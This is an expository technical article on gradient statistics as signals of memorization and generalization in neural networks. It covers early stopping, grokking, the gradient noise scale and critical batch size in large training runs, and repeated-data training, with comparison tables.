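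Ordinary cross-validation is awkward for time-series forecasting because it can train a network on later values and test it on earlier ones. Forouzesh (2023), in *Deep Learning Generalization with Limited and Noisy Labels*, compared disparity with four kinds of cross-validation on three forecasting datasets. Disparity gave the lowest error on each. Its error on bank-risk series was 18.1% of the average value, against 21.2% for the best alternative, but the margin was smaller on cash-machine withdrawals, at 16.4% against 16.6%. For large datasets, Forouzesh found disparity only comparable to some of the other methods.

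### The size of the spread or the direction of the gradients

Forouzesh and Thiran also compared disparity with most of the other gradient measures as stopping signals. For disparity and variance, they stopped training at the fifth rise; for each measure of agreement, at the fifth fall; and for the evidence-based criterion, as soon as it held. The table gives the test errors Forouzesh reports, in percent. For reference, it also includes the lowest error at any point in training, which can't be known without the test set.

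| Stopping signal | MNIST | MNIST, 50% random labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error during training | 4.8 | 13.8 | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| Gradient disparity | 4.8 | 16.7 | 46.0 | 72.0 |
| Gradient variance | 4.8 | 16.7 | 46.0 | 72.0 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 4.8 | 17.9 | 51.6 | 72.6 |
| Evidence-based criterion | 4.8 | 24.6 | 61.8 | 73.2 |
| Sign stiffness | 12.8 | 24.6 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
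| Within-class alignment | 8.3 | 29.4 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Cosine stiffness | 18.3 | 35.7 | 67.1 | 75.4 |
| GSNR | 12.8 | 35.7 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Plain inner product | 22.3 | 37.9 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
| No early stopping | 5.0 | 25.7 | 64.2 | 76.0 |

Disparity and variance were the only signals that never did worse than cross-validation. Forouzesh and Thiran describe them as consistently better, which is fair for every setting except clean MNIST, where they tied with it. Sign stiffness was an exception to the general ranking on CIFAR-10 with random labels, where it was easily the best signal.

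Disparity and variance unsurprisingly stopped training at the same points, since the expected squared disparity is twice the variance of a minibatch gradient. Both measure the size of the spread, whereas cosine and sign stiffness discard the length of the gradients, and GSNR is unchanged when all gradients are scaled by the same factor. The plain inner product keeps the length but estimates the size of the average gradient, not the spread around it, and it was among the worst signals in every column. A growing spread was therefore more useful for deciding when to stop than a loss of common direction.

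This fits the results on the toy datasets, where disparity could not distinguish shared features from private ones. Disparity can still be a good stopping signal without making that distinction, as long as it rises at about the same time as the test loss. Such a rise could occur because the network fits some batches better than others, even if the angles between gradients hardly change.

The comparison tests each measure together with one fixed stopping rule, so I don't think the ranking proves that gradient direction is unrelated to memorization. On clean CIFAR-10, stopping by GSNR left an error of 70.5%, worse than not stopping at all, most likely because the rule stopped training before the network had learned much. Measures of agreement fall as soon as the network fits the easy examples, even in healthy runs, and a rule that stops training after five falls will often be triggered by then.

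### Comparing gradients with the weights

Direction did better in a more recent test. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* compares each example's gradient with the network's weights instead of with other gradients:

alignment of an example = cosine of the angle between its negative gradient and the weights

Gradient-Weight Alignment (GWA) = average alignment / (excess kurtosis of the alignments + 1.2)

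Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and higher when a few examples have extreme values, so GWA falls when a few unusual examples dominate. The constant 1.2 offsets the excess kurtosis of a uniform distribution, which is −1.2. The idea comes from the theoretical result that, on perfectly classifiable data, training long enough with cross-entropy aligns the weights with the negative gradient. If every example has an alignment near 1, the gradients must also point in similar directions. The converse doesn't hold, because gradients can point in similar directions while being perpendicular to the weights.

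The method uses only the weights of the last layer, where per-example gradients take almost no extra computation. Including earlier layers made the signal worse. Each run trains for a fixed number of steps, and the method selects the stopping point with the highest GWA after the first 10% of training.

The experiments used a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The datasets were ImageNet and a version of CIFAR-10 with labelling errors made by human annotators. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

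| Network and data | 10% validation set | 1% validation set | Disparity | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 75.2 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 82.3 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 73.0 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.2 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 71.3 |

GWA narrowly beat the 10% validation set in all four rows, but it had more training data. When every method trained on the same 90% of the data, the validation set did better in every setting, by up to 0.35 points. GWA's advantage therefore came from the extra examples, as did much of disparity's advantage over cross-validation.

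Disparity did badly here. Stopping after five rises in disparity consistently ended training too early, while waiting for five rises in a row usually never triggered a stop. On ImageNet, the transformer's accuracy varied by almost 14 points between the three runs. ConvNeXt trained to the end, and its final accuracy was as good as at the stopping point chosen using the 10% validation set. These networks trained with Adam or a close variant, and Forouzesh and Thiran had warned that disparity alone may be insufficient with Adam. Still, the result shows that the successes on small datasets may not carry over to large training runs.

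In the same experiments, gradient direction tracked validation accuracy better than gradient size did, the reverse of the earlier comparison. In a run that overfitted wrong labels, GWA had a rank correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy. The average length of the gradients had correlations of 0.24 and 0.90, so it mostly reflected how well the network fitted its training data. The two comparisons used different measures of both size and direction, so they don't contradict each other, but neither settles which matters more.

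### From a stopping point to a verdict on a network

A good stopping signal can fail to show whether a finished network has memorized its training data. Stopping requires detecting a change within one run, but judging a finished network requires a value that means the same thing in different runs. The clearest example is sign stiffness, which was the best stopping signal in the comparison on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels random. Its value was higher with random labels than with correct ones, so using it to compare the two finished networks would have identified the wrong one as the better generalizer.

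Disparity works better for comparing runs. It was generally higher when a larger share of the labels was random, and in some tests this difference appeared early in training, before the generalization gap showed one. But disparity also depends on the batch size and the number of parameters, and its correlation with test loss over a run ranged from 0.19 to 0.98 across eight settings. In one run with Adam, disparity rose in time to give a sensible stopping point, but it began to fall after about 20 epochs while the test loss kept rising, so a single late reading would have suggested that the network was improving.

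GWA has a similar weakness. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, GWA started near zero, rose sharply as memorization began and later declined. Stopping at the highest GWA would have selected a network that was memorizing. With 40% wrong labels, the mislabelled images were easiest to distinguish around the best stopping point, at about epoch 50, when their alignments tended to be negative. As the network later fit these images, their alignments moved back towards zero and they became harder to distinguish.

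Test loss is also an imperfect stand-in for memorization. In one of Forouzesh and Thiran's MNIST runs, training past the stopping point raised the test loss but left the test error unchanged, because the network had only become more confident in its mistakes. Conversely, the small language model with the planted social security number had already memorized the number when its held-out loss was lowest, so even a rule that stopped training exactly then would have been too late to prevent it.

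To compare finished networks, Forouzesh developed a separate measure, susceptibility, which reflects how readily a network learns a small batch of randomly labeled examples. Forouzesh tested it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels random, discarding roughly the more susceptible half of the networks and ranking the rest by training accuracy. With a batch of 128 examples, this ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by test accuracy, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by accuracy on 128 held-out examples with noisy labels.

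## Networks that memorize first and generalize later

Early stopping relies on a network learning first and memorizing later. In grokking the order is reversed. The network fits its training data perfectly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then generalizes. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic. The training examples are the same before and after the change, and training accuracy is 100% both times, but the average memorization score, in Feldman's sense, falls from close to 1 to close to 0. Grokking can therefore be used to test whether a gradient measure responds to memorization or only to how well the network fits its data.

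### Three phases of modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network grokked even though every step used the full batch, so grokking doesn't need minibatch noise.

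The finished network turns each number into angles on a circle, at five frequencies, and adds the angles. Once the team knew these frequencies, they could look for them in the network's output at any earlier point in training. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training data. A rise in this loss during training means the network has come to rely on the rotation method for sums it had memorized. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies and a constant term.

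| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network builds the general method while the test loss is still flat, and test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorized solution. A gradient measure that changes thousands of epochs before the jump could therefore reflect a real change in the network. The network never generalized on this task without weight decay or some other regularization, so researchers can use an unregularized run as a control.

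### Why gradients say little after memorization

Once the network has fitted its data, the loss gradient is tiny and no longer drives the change. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates this with a model that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2:

output = w₁ × (first number) + w₂ × (second number)

Any weights that sum to 2 give zero loss. Starting from (−1, 1), the model reaches about (0, 2) within roughly ten steps. It now fits its example but outputs 8 for 3 + 4. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of zero-loss solutions to about (1, 1), the shortest weight vector on the line and the one that adds correctly. The loss gradient always points along (1, 1), at right angles to this movement. With only one example, coherence is 1 and the noise scale is 0 throughout, so neither changes when the model starts to generalize.

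Musat proves a general version for squared-error loss and very weak weight decay. Near the zero-loss solutions, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction along the set of solutions is at most a constant times the distance to the nearest solution. The loss only keeps the network close to these solutions, while weight decay moves it along them. The proof doesn't cover the strong weight decay and AdamW used in many grokking experiments, but it explains why a measure based on loss gradients could miss the change from memorizing to generalizing.

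The noise scale also depends on whether weight decay counts as part of the gradient. Weight decay adds the same vector to every per-example gradient, so it changes the average gradient G but not the total variance tr(Σ). When plain gradient descent converges, the average loss gradient and the weight-decay term cancel, so the noise scale is infinite if the calculation includes weight decay and finite if it doesn't. If weight decay is left out, the length of G depends on the weights and the strength of the decay, which need not reflect how well the examples agree.

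Rounding is a more practical problem. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability it gave the right answer was about that far below 1. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so only about four rounding steps separate that probability from 1. Gradients calculated from it would be very coarse, and the noise scale is a ratio of two quantities calculated from those gradients. Fitted examples also lower coherence, as they do in any training run.

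### Gradient entropy and Adam's variance

No published study appears to have directly measured the noise scale or coherence across the grokking transition. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tracked other gradient statistics, most of which don't measure how gradients differ between examples.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, measured absolute gradient entropy, which sums over the entries gᵢ of the gradient:

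entropy = −Σ |gᵢ| ln |gᵢ|

On addition modulo 97, it rose as training accuracy rose and fell as test accuracy rose, in all three training methods they compared. The fall coincided with generalization, though they showed no run that failed to generalize. They interpret the fall as the network compressing what it has memorized into a general pattern.

A simpler explanation is that the gradients shrank. If a gradient has 1,000 entries of size 0.01, its entropy is about 46. If every entry becomes 100 times smaller, the entropy falls to 0.9, even though the gradient's direction hasn't changed. One of the paper's plots fits this explanation. The entropy of the raw gradients spiked around step 500, but the entropy changed smoothly for gradients that the paper's method had reweighted and rescaled to a fixed length.

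In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) argue that gradient variance has to build up before a network can generalize. Their "variance" is Adam's running average of squared gradients. Because they trained on the full batch, it reflects the recent size of the average gradient and contains no information about differences between examples. When it is large, Adam takes shorter steps, which allow the network to settle where the loss is more sharply curved. With a modulus of 41, the curvature at the generalizing solution was 721 times the initial stability limit. The network generalized only after about 200,000 steps, when the running average had risen far enough.

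This signal appears before generalization, but the evidence that it causes generalization is mixed. Stronger weight decay made the network generalize sooner but also lowered the peak of the running average, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that generalization depends on that average rising. Some of Acharya and Dhakal's failed runs used a modulus below 23, which also means far fewer possible sums, and others replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent plus random noise. Neither is a clean control, because the task or the optimizer changed too.

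### Two opposite results for gradient avalanches

Two April 2026 papers by Wang appear to conflict on whether a gradient statistic rises or falls at the transition. It rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, but fell from 1.12 to 0.92 on modular addition in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*.

The statistic, D, comes from a simulation borrowed from earthquake models. Wang places the network's parameters on a random graph and marks the largest 10% of gradient entries as active. Each active entry passes 30% of its value to its neighbors, which may become active in turn. The number of activations is the size of the avalanche. Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of parameters N and fits

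largest avalanche ∝ N^D

Doubling the number of parameters doubles the largest avalanche if D = 1, the value for purely random gradients, and multiplies it by about 2.3 if D = 1.2. D is therefore a slope measured across networks of different sizes. It describes the way large gradient entries spread between parameters, not whether the gradients of different examples agree.

The upward crossing comes from XOR, a task with four possible inputs, and the second paper also reports it. The conflicting results therefore come from different tasks. The first paper states that a companion study found the "identical" pattern on modular addition, but the numbers in the second paper contradict this.

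The most likely reason for the difference is that the two transitions are different events. On XOR, the network trains and is tested on the same four inputs, so accuracy jumps when it first fits its training data. On modular addition, held-out accuracy jumps after the network has already fitted its training data, so there is no reason to expect the same change in both cases. The experiments also used different architectures and optimizers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

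Wang offers another explanation, that the two tasks start on opposite sides of D = 1 and that this value attracts both. The numbers fit this poorly, because D passes through 1 on both tasks and keeps going, and on XOR it ends up twice as far from 1 as it started.

Even on modular addition alone, D would be hard to use as a monitor. The crossing appears only after Wang rescales training time by the epoch at which each network generalized, which nobody knows in advance. As a check, Wang also stopped the simulation from altering the training updates. This changed D by up to 0.14, which is more than its distance from 1 either before or after the transition.

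The comparison with failed runs is less useful than it first appears. Runs that never generalized kept a D above 1, and at epoch 100 their D was 1.75, compared with 1.02 for runs that eventually generalized. Wang describes this as a warning 100 to 200 epochs ahead. But some networks generalized as early as epoch 29, so the successful group at epoch 100 probably included networks that had already made the transition. The failed runs also covered a different range of model widths, which matters because D is a slope fitted across model sizes.

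### Swapping two minibatches

The closest thing to a test of minibatch disagreement is the commutator defect in Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. Take a step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, return to the starting point, and take the steps in the opposite order. The defect is

distance between the two end points / (length of step on A × length of step on B)

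For small steps this is approximately

|H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|)

where g is a minibatch's gradient and H is its curvature matrix, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Two identical batches have a defect of zero. But so do two batches with completely different gradients if the loss has no curvature, so the defect measures something narrower than disagreement.

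Xu tested the defect on SCAN, where a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task that asks for the nesting depth of parentheses. The defect rose before generalization in all 15 parenthesis runs that generalized, and in all 11 SCAN runs that generalized and had a detectable rise. These counts leave out runs that never generalized, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. In earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu found that the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization.

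The warning also gives little indication of when the network will generalize. At slow learning rates, it came when 90–97% of the time to generalization remained. Xu's fitted formula for SCAN, lead = 0.149 × (steps to generalization)^1.18, can't hold for runs that take more than about 39,000 steps to generalize, because it would put the warning before the start of training.

Shrinking gradients may explain part of the rise. If both gradients shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, the defect grows tenfold. A tenfold rise is one of the two conditions Xu uses to detect an onset. With cross-entropy, the curvature usually shrinks too once examples are fitted, so this effect may be weaker.

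Xu also increased the defect during training, which made networks generalize about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on parentheses but had no effect on modular arithmetic. If a larger conflict between batches were a sign of memorization, one would expect the increase to delay generalization. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the defect rose would have interrupted these runs before they generalized.

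Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, split the gradients from successive training steps into a fast-changing part, which they associate with overfitting, and a slow-changing part, which they associate with generalization. Amplifying the slow part sped up grokking by a factor of more than 50. Zhou and colleagues saw much smaller gains in their own set-up. The moving-average version of Grokfast reduced the steps needed on subtraction from 4,330 to 2,990, but on addition it needed 1,780, slightly more than the 1,650 of ordinary training.

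*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) changed only the order of the training examples in modular arithmetic with a modulus of 9,973. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs, while reshuffling the same examples left test accuracy at 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. LeDoux states that gradient statistics within batches were indistinguishable between structured and random orders. If that holds throughout training, the noise scale within a batch can't distinguish a network that will generalize from one that won't. The claim is worth checking late in training, when only one of the two networks has learned the rule.

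### Signals from weights and activations

Some of the better-controlled results don't involve gradients. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, studied the last layer of a transformer, which turns its internal signals into scores for each possible answer. The log-alignment ratio is high when the layer's weights and incoming signals concentrate on the same few directions. If they share k directions equally, out of n possible,

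ratio = 1 − ½ logₙ k

With n = 128, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to all 128 directions and 0.65 to about 30. Across 12 tasks, the ratio was lower when the network had just memorized than when it generalized, and highest at the end of training. On four tasks, which served as controls, the network never generalized and the ratio stayed at or below 0.65. The ratio rose above 0.65 in the networks that generalized. Shehper and Vaswani found this threshold in the same runs, so it needs testing on new ones.

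They also trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, five of which overfitted. The ratio fell faster as overfitting approached, and the difference between it and the ratio from a run on far more data tracked the generalization gap. In one model, the ratio also fell faster, but the model had not overfitted when training ended, so the faster decline could have been an early warning or a false alarm.

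Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which inputs to combine. Their average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around generalization, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held. High similarity is ambiguous, though, because the heads also became identical (a similarity of 1) when training collapsed under extremely strong weight decay. Verma's controls included random labels and weight decay too weak for grokking. A classifier that combined these signals at epoch 1,000 with the weight-decay setting, the size of the weights and test accuracy predicted the long-run outcome with an AUC of about 0.80. This was below the 0.85 Verma had required in advance, so Verma describes the signals as correlational only.

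| Signal | Timing relative to generalization | Runs that never generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient entropy | coincides | none shown |
| Adam's running squared gradient | leads | yes, with a different task or optimizer |
| Avalanche dimension | coincides after rescaling time | yes, with different model widths |
| Commutator defect | leads | not in the lead-time counts |
| Log-alignment ratio | rises before and keeps rising after | yes, four tasks |
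| Attention-head similarity | coincides, then reverses | yes, random labels and weak weight decay |

Some changes come long after a network generalizes. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions a network uses to represent its inputs, kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalization. In one comparison, two settings had nearly the same rank at the transition to generalization, 46 and 48. With more training, the first stayed near 42 and the second fell to 12.

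Truong also cites a measure of synchronization between the network's Fourier components that changes about 1,700 steps before generalization. In work by Tang and colleagues, which Truong cites too, the shape of the embedding changes about 1,000 steps after generalization. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) describes such changes in shape as aligned with the transition, so the order of events can depend on how one dates them.

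Testing the noise scale directly would take little compute by current standards. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only about 3,830 examples, few enough to compute every per-example gradient at regular intervals. The measurements would have to use high-precision arithmetic and continue well past the transition. A natural control is the same network with weight decay too weak for it to generalize. If coherence rose during circuit formation in the first network but not in the control, the rise would reflect the change of solution and not just how well the network fits the training data.

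## Gradient noise in large training runs

Engineers measure the gradient noise scale in large training runs to help them choose a batch size, and these measurements are far more common than those from studies of memorization. In many of these runs, a language model sees each text only once and can hardly overfit, so the measurements show how the noise scale behaves when training is going well.

### Choosing a batch size

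Larger batches give more accurate gradients, so training takes fewer steps but uses more examples in total. For most tasks, McCandlish and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given loss closely follows

(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (examples / minimum examples − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples a task needs divided by the minimum number of steps it needs. Training at that batch size takes twice both minimums. If a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000, and training with it takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples. Batches of 4,000 would reduce the steps to 12,500 but raise the examples to 50 million.

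Measuring the critical batch size in this way takes many complete runs, whereas the noise scale can be measured in only one, and in theory the two are about equal. Both tend to grow during training, so engineers often enlarge the batch as they go. According to *LIBRA* (2026), they still set these schedules by hand. Llama 3's batch, for example, grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-billion-parameter model whose batch grew from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens over 2 trillion tokens of training.

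### Measurements across models and tasks

The largest public collection of measurements is the OpenGNS dataset from Aach and colleagues. It covers 433 training runs: 178 of GPT-style language models on web text, 180 of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 75 of image-generating diffusion models. The networks have between 11 million and 1 billion parameters. The noise scale grew as the loss fell, reaching about a million tokens in the language models and tens of thousands of images in the classifiers, but only hundreds of images in the diffusion models.

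At the same training loss, small and large models had roughly the same noise scale. Large models ended up with higher values mainly because they reached a lower loss. McCandlish and colleagues had found the same in 2018 with LSTMs, an older type of language model. So after a given amount of training, the better model will usually have the higher noise scale, and anyone who took a high value as a sign of memorization would wrongly suspect the better model.

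The 2018 measurements covered a wider range of tasks, including the video game Dota:

| Task (unit) | Noise scale at start | Average noise scale | Average critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier (images) | 50 | 900 | 200 |
| SVHN classifier (images) | 300 | 4,000 | 500 |
| SVHN autoencoder (images) | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| ImageNet classifier (images) | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| LSTM language model (tokens) | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
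| Dota, one against one (frames) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The noise scale can depend more on the task than on how well the network has learned. The SVHN classifier and the SVHN autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, were trained on the same photographs of house numbers, yet their average noise scales differ by a factor of 2,000. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that a model that has to reproduce a whole image may learn more from each example than one that only has to name a digit. The noise scale usually grows during training, but the autoencoder's was about 2 both at the start and on average.

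### Why the noise scale rises in healthy runs

As a model approaches the lowest loss it can reach, the average gradient shrinks towards zero, but the examples still differ from one another, so the noise scale rises. McCandlish and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every example has the same bowl-shaped loss, centred on a different point. With a single parameter θ, it becomes

loss on example i = ½(θ − cᵢ)²

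where the values cᵢ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The gradients then have an average of θ and a variance of 1, so the noise scale is 1/θ². When training moves θ from 1 to 0.1, the noise scale rises from 1 to 100, while the expected loss on a new example falls from 1 to about 0.5. As in the earlier example of fitting a line with one weight, memorization plays no part in the change.

A second reason is that networks learn common patterns first. McCandlish and colleagues compare these to low-hanging fruit, which leaves a long tail of more complicated things to learn. Suppose one pattern occurs in half of all documents and 50 others occur in 1% each. Until the model has learned a pattern, each document containing it contributes a gradient of length 1 in a direction specific to that pattern, at right angles to the others. The noise scale is then:

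| | Before learning the common pattern | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the average gradient | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| Total variance | 0.745 | 0.495 |
| Noise scale (documents) | 2.9 | 99 |

The noise scale has grown 34-fold because each pattern the model has yet to learn appears in fewer documents. But in a collection of a million documents, each of these rare patterns still occurs 10,000 times, so learning it will help the model predict new text.

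In OpenGNS, the noise scale grew as the language models' training loss fell. The models trained on 20 billion tokens from a collection of 100 billion, so they saw each text at most once, apart from duplicates in the collection. The loss on each batch was computed before the model learned from it, so the training loss also measured performance on new text. A rise in the noise scale alone is therefore not a sign of memorization, since it can accompany real improvement.

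Gradients can also come into outright conflict while a model is improving. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 to 472 million parameters and tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed. They measured how far these changes cancelled out:

interference = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the absolute changes

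Early in training, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, improvements account for 75% of the total change and deteriorations for 25%. At 0.95, the split is 52.5% to 47.5%, so deteriorations on some tokens nearly cancel the improvements on others. Progress slowed sharply at this point but didn't stop. The largest model's loss fell from about 3.16 at the slowdown to 2.80 at the end.

Mircea and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are "systematically opposed", and the changes in loss support that explanation, because loss rose on many tokens. Their gradient measurements are weaker evidence, because they applied the same formula to each parameter's gradients, and it also gives high values for unrelated gradients. If 10,000 tokens each pushed a parameter up or down at random with equal force, the formula would give about 0.99.

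### The effect of the learning rate

An engineer can raise the noise scale without changing what the model has learned. McCandlish and colleagues briefly reduced the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 in an image classifier and a language model. In both, the noise scale rose by the same factor, then returned to roughly its original value when they restored the ratio.

Large steps keep the parameters bouncing around on the slopes of the loss surface, where the average gradient is long. Smaller steps let them settle closer to the bottom, where it is short, while the spread of the gradients hardly changes. For the one-parameter model, once the bouncing has become steady and as long as steps are small,

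noise scale ≈ 2 × batch size / (learning rate × curvature)

McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio of learning rate to batch size the "temperature" of training. In OpenGNS, changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed a language model's noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. When Aach and colleagues compared only runs with well-chosen learning rates, the noise scale followed nearly the same path even though batch sizes differed by up to a factor of 16.

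Most large runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which should raise the noise scale just when an engineer might start to worry about overfitting. On ImageNet, the noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 in the main phase of training and reached hundreds of thousands or even millions after the learning rate dropped. The language models and classifiers in OpenGNS also finished at 10% of their peak learning rate, so the schedule probably explains part of the growth in their noise scale. It can't be the whole explanation, because McCandlish and colleagues used constant learning rates for most tasks and still saw the noise scale grow.

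### Where the noise scale and the critical batch size diverge

Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on OLMo 1B and 7B, two language models with public checkpoints and training data. They measured the critical batch size directly by continuing training from a checkpoint in several branches, each with a different batch size and a learning rate adjusted to match. After 2 billion tokens, they compared the losses. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

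In both OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues also measured the noise scale on text the models had not trained on, and found that it was several orders of magnitude lower. The noise scale followed a similar path over training in OLMo 1B, but did not clearly do so in OLMo 7B. They conclude that it is not a reliable stand-in for the critical batch size.

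Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Aach and colleagues point out that the branching test checks whether the loss recovers, so it is closer to finding the largest batch that does no lasting harm than to finding the point where efficiency halves. With a stricter definition that allows only 20% overhead, they also found that the noise scale was too low for language and diffusion models, though by much less. It was too high for image classifiers, but that gap largely closed under the original definition.

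The rest may come from curvature, which the usual noise scale leaves out. Suppose a model has a steep direction with curvature 100 and a flat direction with curvature 1, and the gradient variance is 1 in both. Training has reduced the squared average gradient to 0.001 in the steep direction, but it is still 0.1 in the flat one. The usual noise scale is 2/0.101, or about 20, while the version weighted by curvature is 101/0.2, or 505.

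Aach and colleagues suspect that rare tokens create this kind of imbalance in language models. A word that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects the average loss, so the directions that matter only for that word are nearly flat. A low noise scale may mean that a few flat directions still have a large average gradient, even if examples disagree almost completely in all other directions. The absolute size of the noise scale, whether high or low, is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about memorization.

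### Training on repeated text

Runs that repeat their data could provide a more direct test because they are known to overfit. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a language model training run with 100 passes over the same text. Validation loss was lowest after 16 passes, then rose steadily.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by fixing the total number of training tokens and varying the number of passes. In a model with 59 million parameters, two passes over 25 billion tokens worked almost as well as one pass over 50 billion. With 32 passes over a correspondingly smaller dataset, the loss was 1.4 times what it was with fresh data in a model with 31 million parameters, and 3.8 times in one with 472 million. The larger models' training loss was still falling, a clear sign of overfitting.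 If the noise scale reflects memorization, it should differ between the 32-pass and single-pass runs at the same training loss.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batch size affects how soon a model overfits when it trains repeatedly on the same data. With batches of 64 sequences, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens reached its best validation loss, 2.977, after 20 passes. With batches of 512, its best loss was 3.124, after 8 passes, and the gap between training and validation loss was larger. Min suggests that the noisier steps of small batches protect against overfitting. But batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64, apparently because the many extra steps also led to overfitting.

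Comparing raw minibatch gradients would probably give the wrong answer here. If the per-example spread is the same, gradients from batches of 64 have eight times the variance of gradients from batches of 512. The run with smaller batches would then show more disagreement between minibatches, even though it overfits less. The noise scale corrects for batch size, so it avoids this error.

None of these three studies appears to report the noise scale. The closest available data are from the CIFAR-10 runs in OpenGNS, which trained classifiers for 200 epochs without weight decay. Aach and colleagues published the noise scale, its two components and the validation accuracy for these runs, but did not examine whether the noise scale tracks overfitting. McCandlish and colleagues compared the critical batch sizes for training loss and test loss on three small image datasets. The two agreed early on,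 but the critical batch size for test loss dipped slightly at the very end. The paper does not explain the dip, and the dip does not show whether the noise scale itself responds to overfitting.

If the one-parameter model trains to completion on n examples, θ ends up at the average of their cᵢ values. The average training gradient is then zero, so the noise scale on the training examples is infinite. On new examples, the squared average gradient is typically about 1/n, which gives a noise scale of about n. This suggests that the two measurements differ clearly only once the noise scale approaches the number of training examples. The language models in OpenGNS were far below that point, with a noise scale of at most about a million tokens and 20 billion tokens of training text. A model that makes many passes over a small dataset could reach it.

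## Gradients of individual memorized examples

The noise scale and coherence summarize a whole training set, so a handful of memorized examples can be too few to affect them noticeably. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 examples have gradients of length 1 and a coherence of 0.1, which gives a noise scale of 9. The other ten have wrong labels, and their gradients are equally long but at right angles to all the others. Including these ten raises the noise scale only to 9.02. They can be identified by computing the cosine between each example's gradient and the average gradient, which is about 0.32 for a typical ordinary example and almost zero for each of the ten.

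Feldman's score, which compares models trained with and without an example, is the natural standard for judging such per-example signals. As *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) notes, the compute needed for retraining has led researchers to propose substitutes that need less, but they have not all tested these substitutes against the same definition of memorization.

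### Recited and recollected text

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) follows 128 texts through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. A text counts as memorized if the final model, given the first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Of the 64 memorized texts, 32 appeared more than five times in the training data ("recited") and 32 appeared at most five times ("recollected"). The other 64 were controls that the model could not reproduce, half of which also appeared more than five times.

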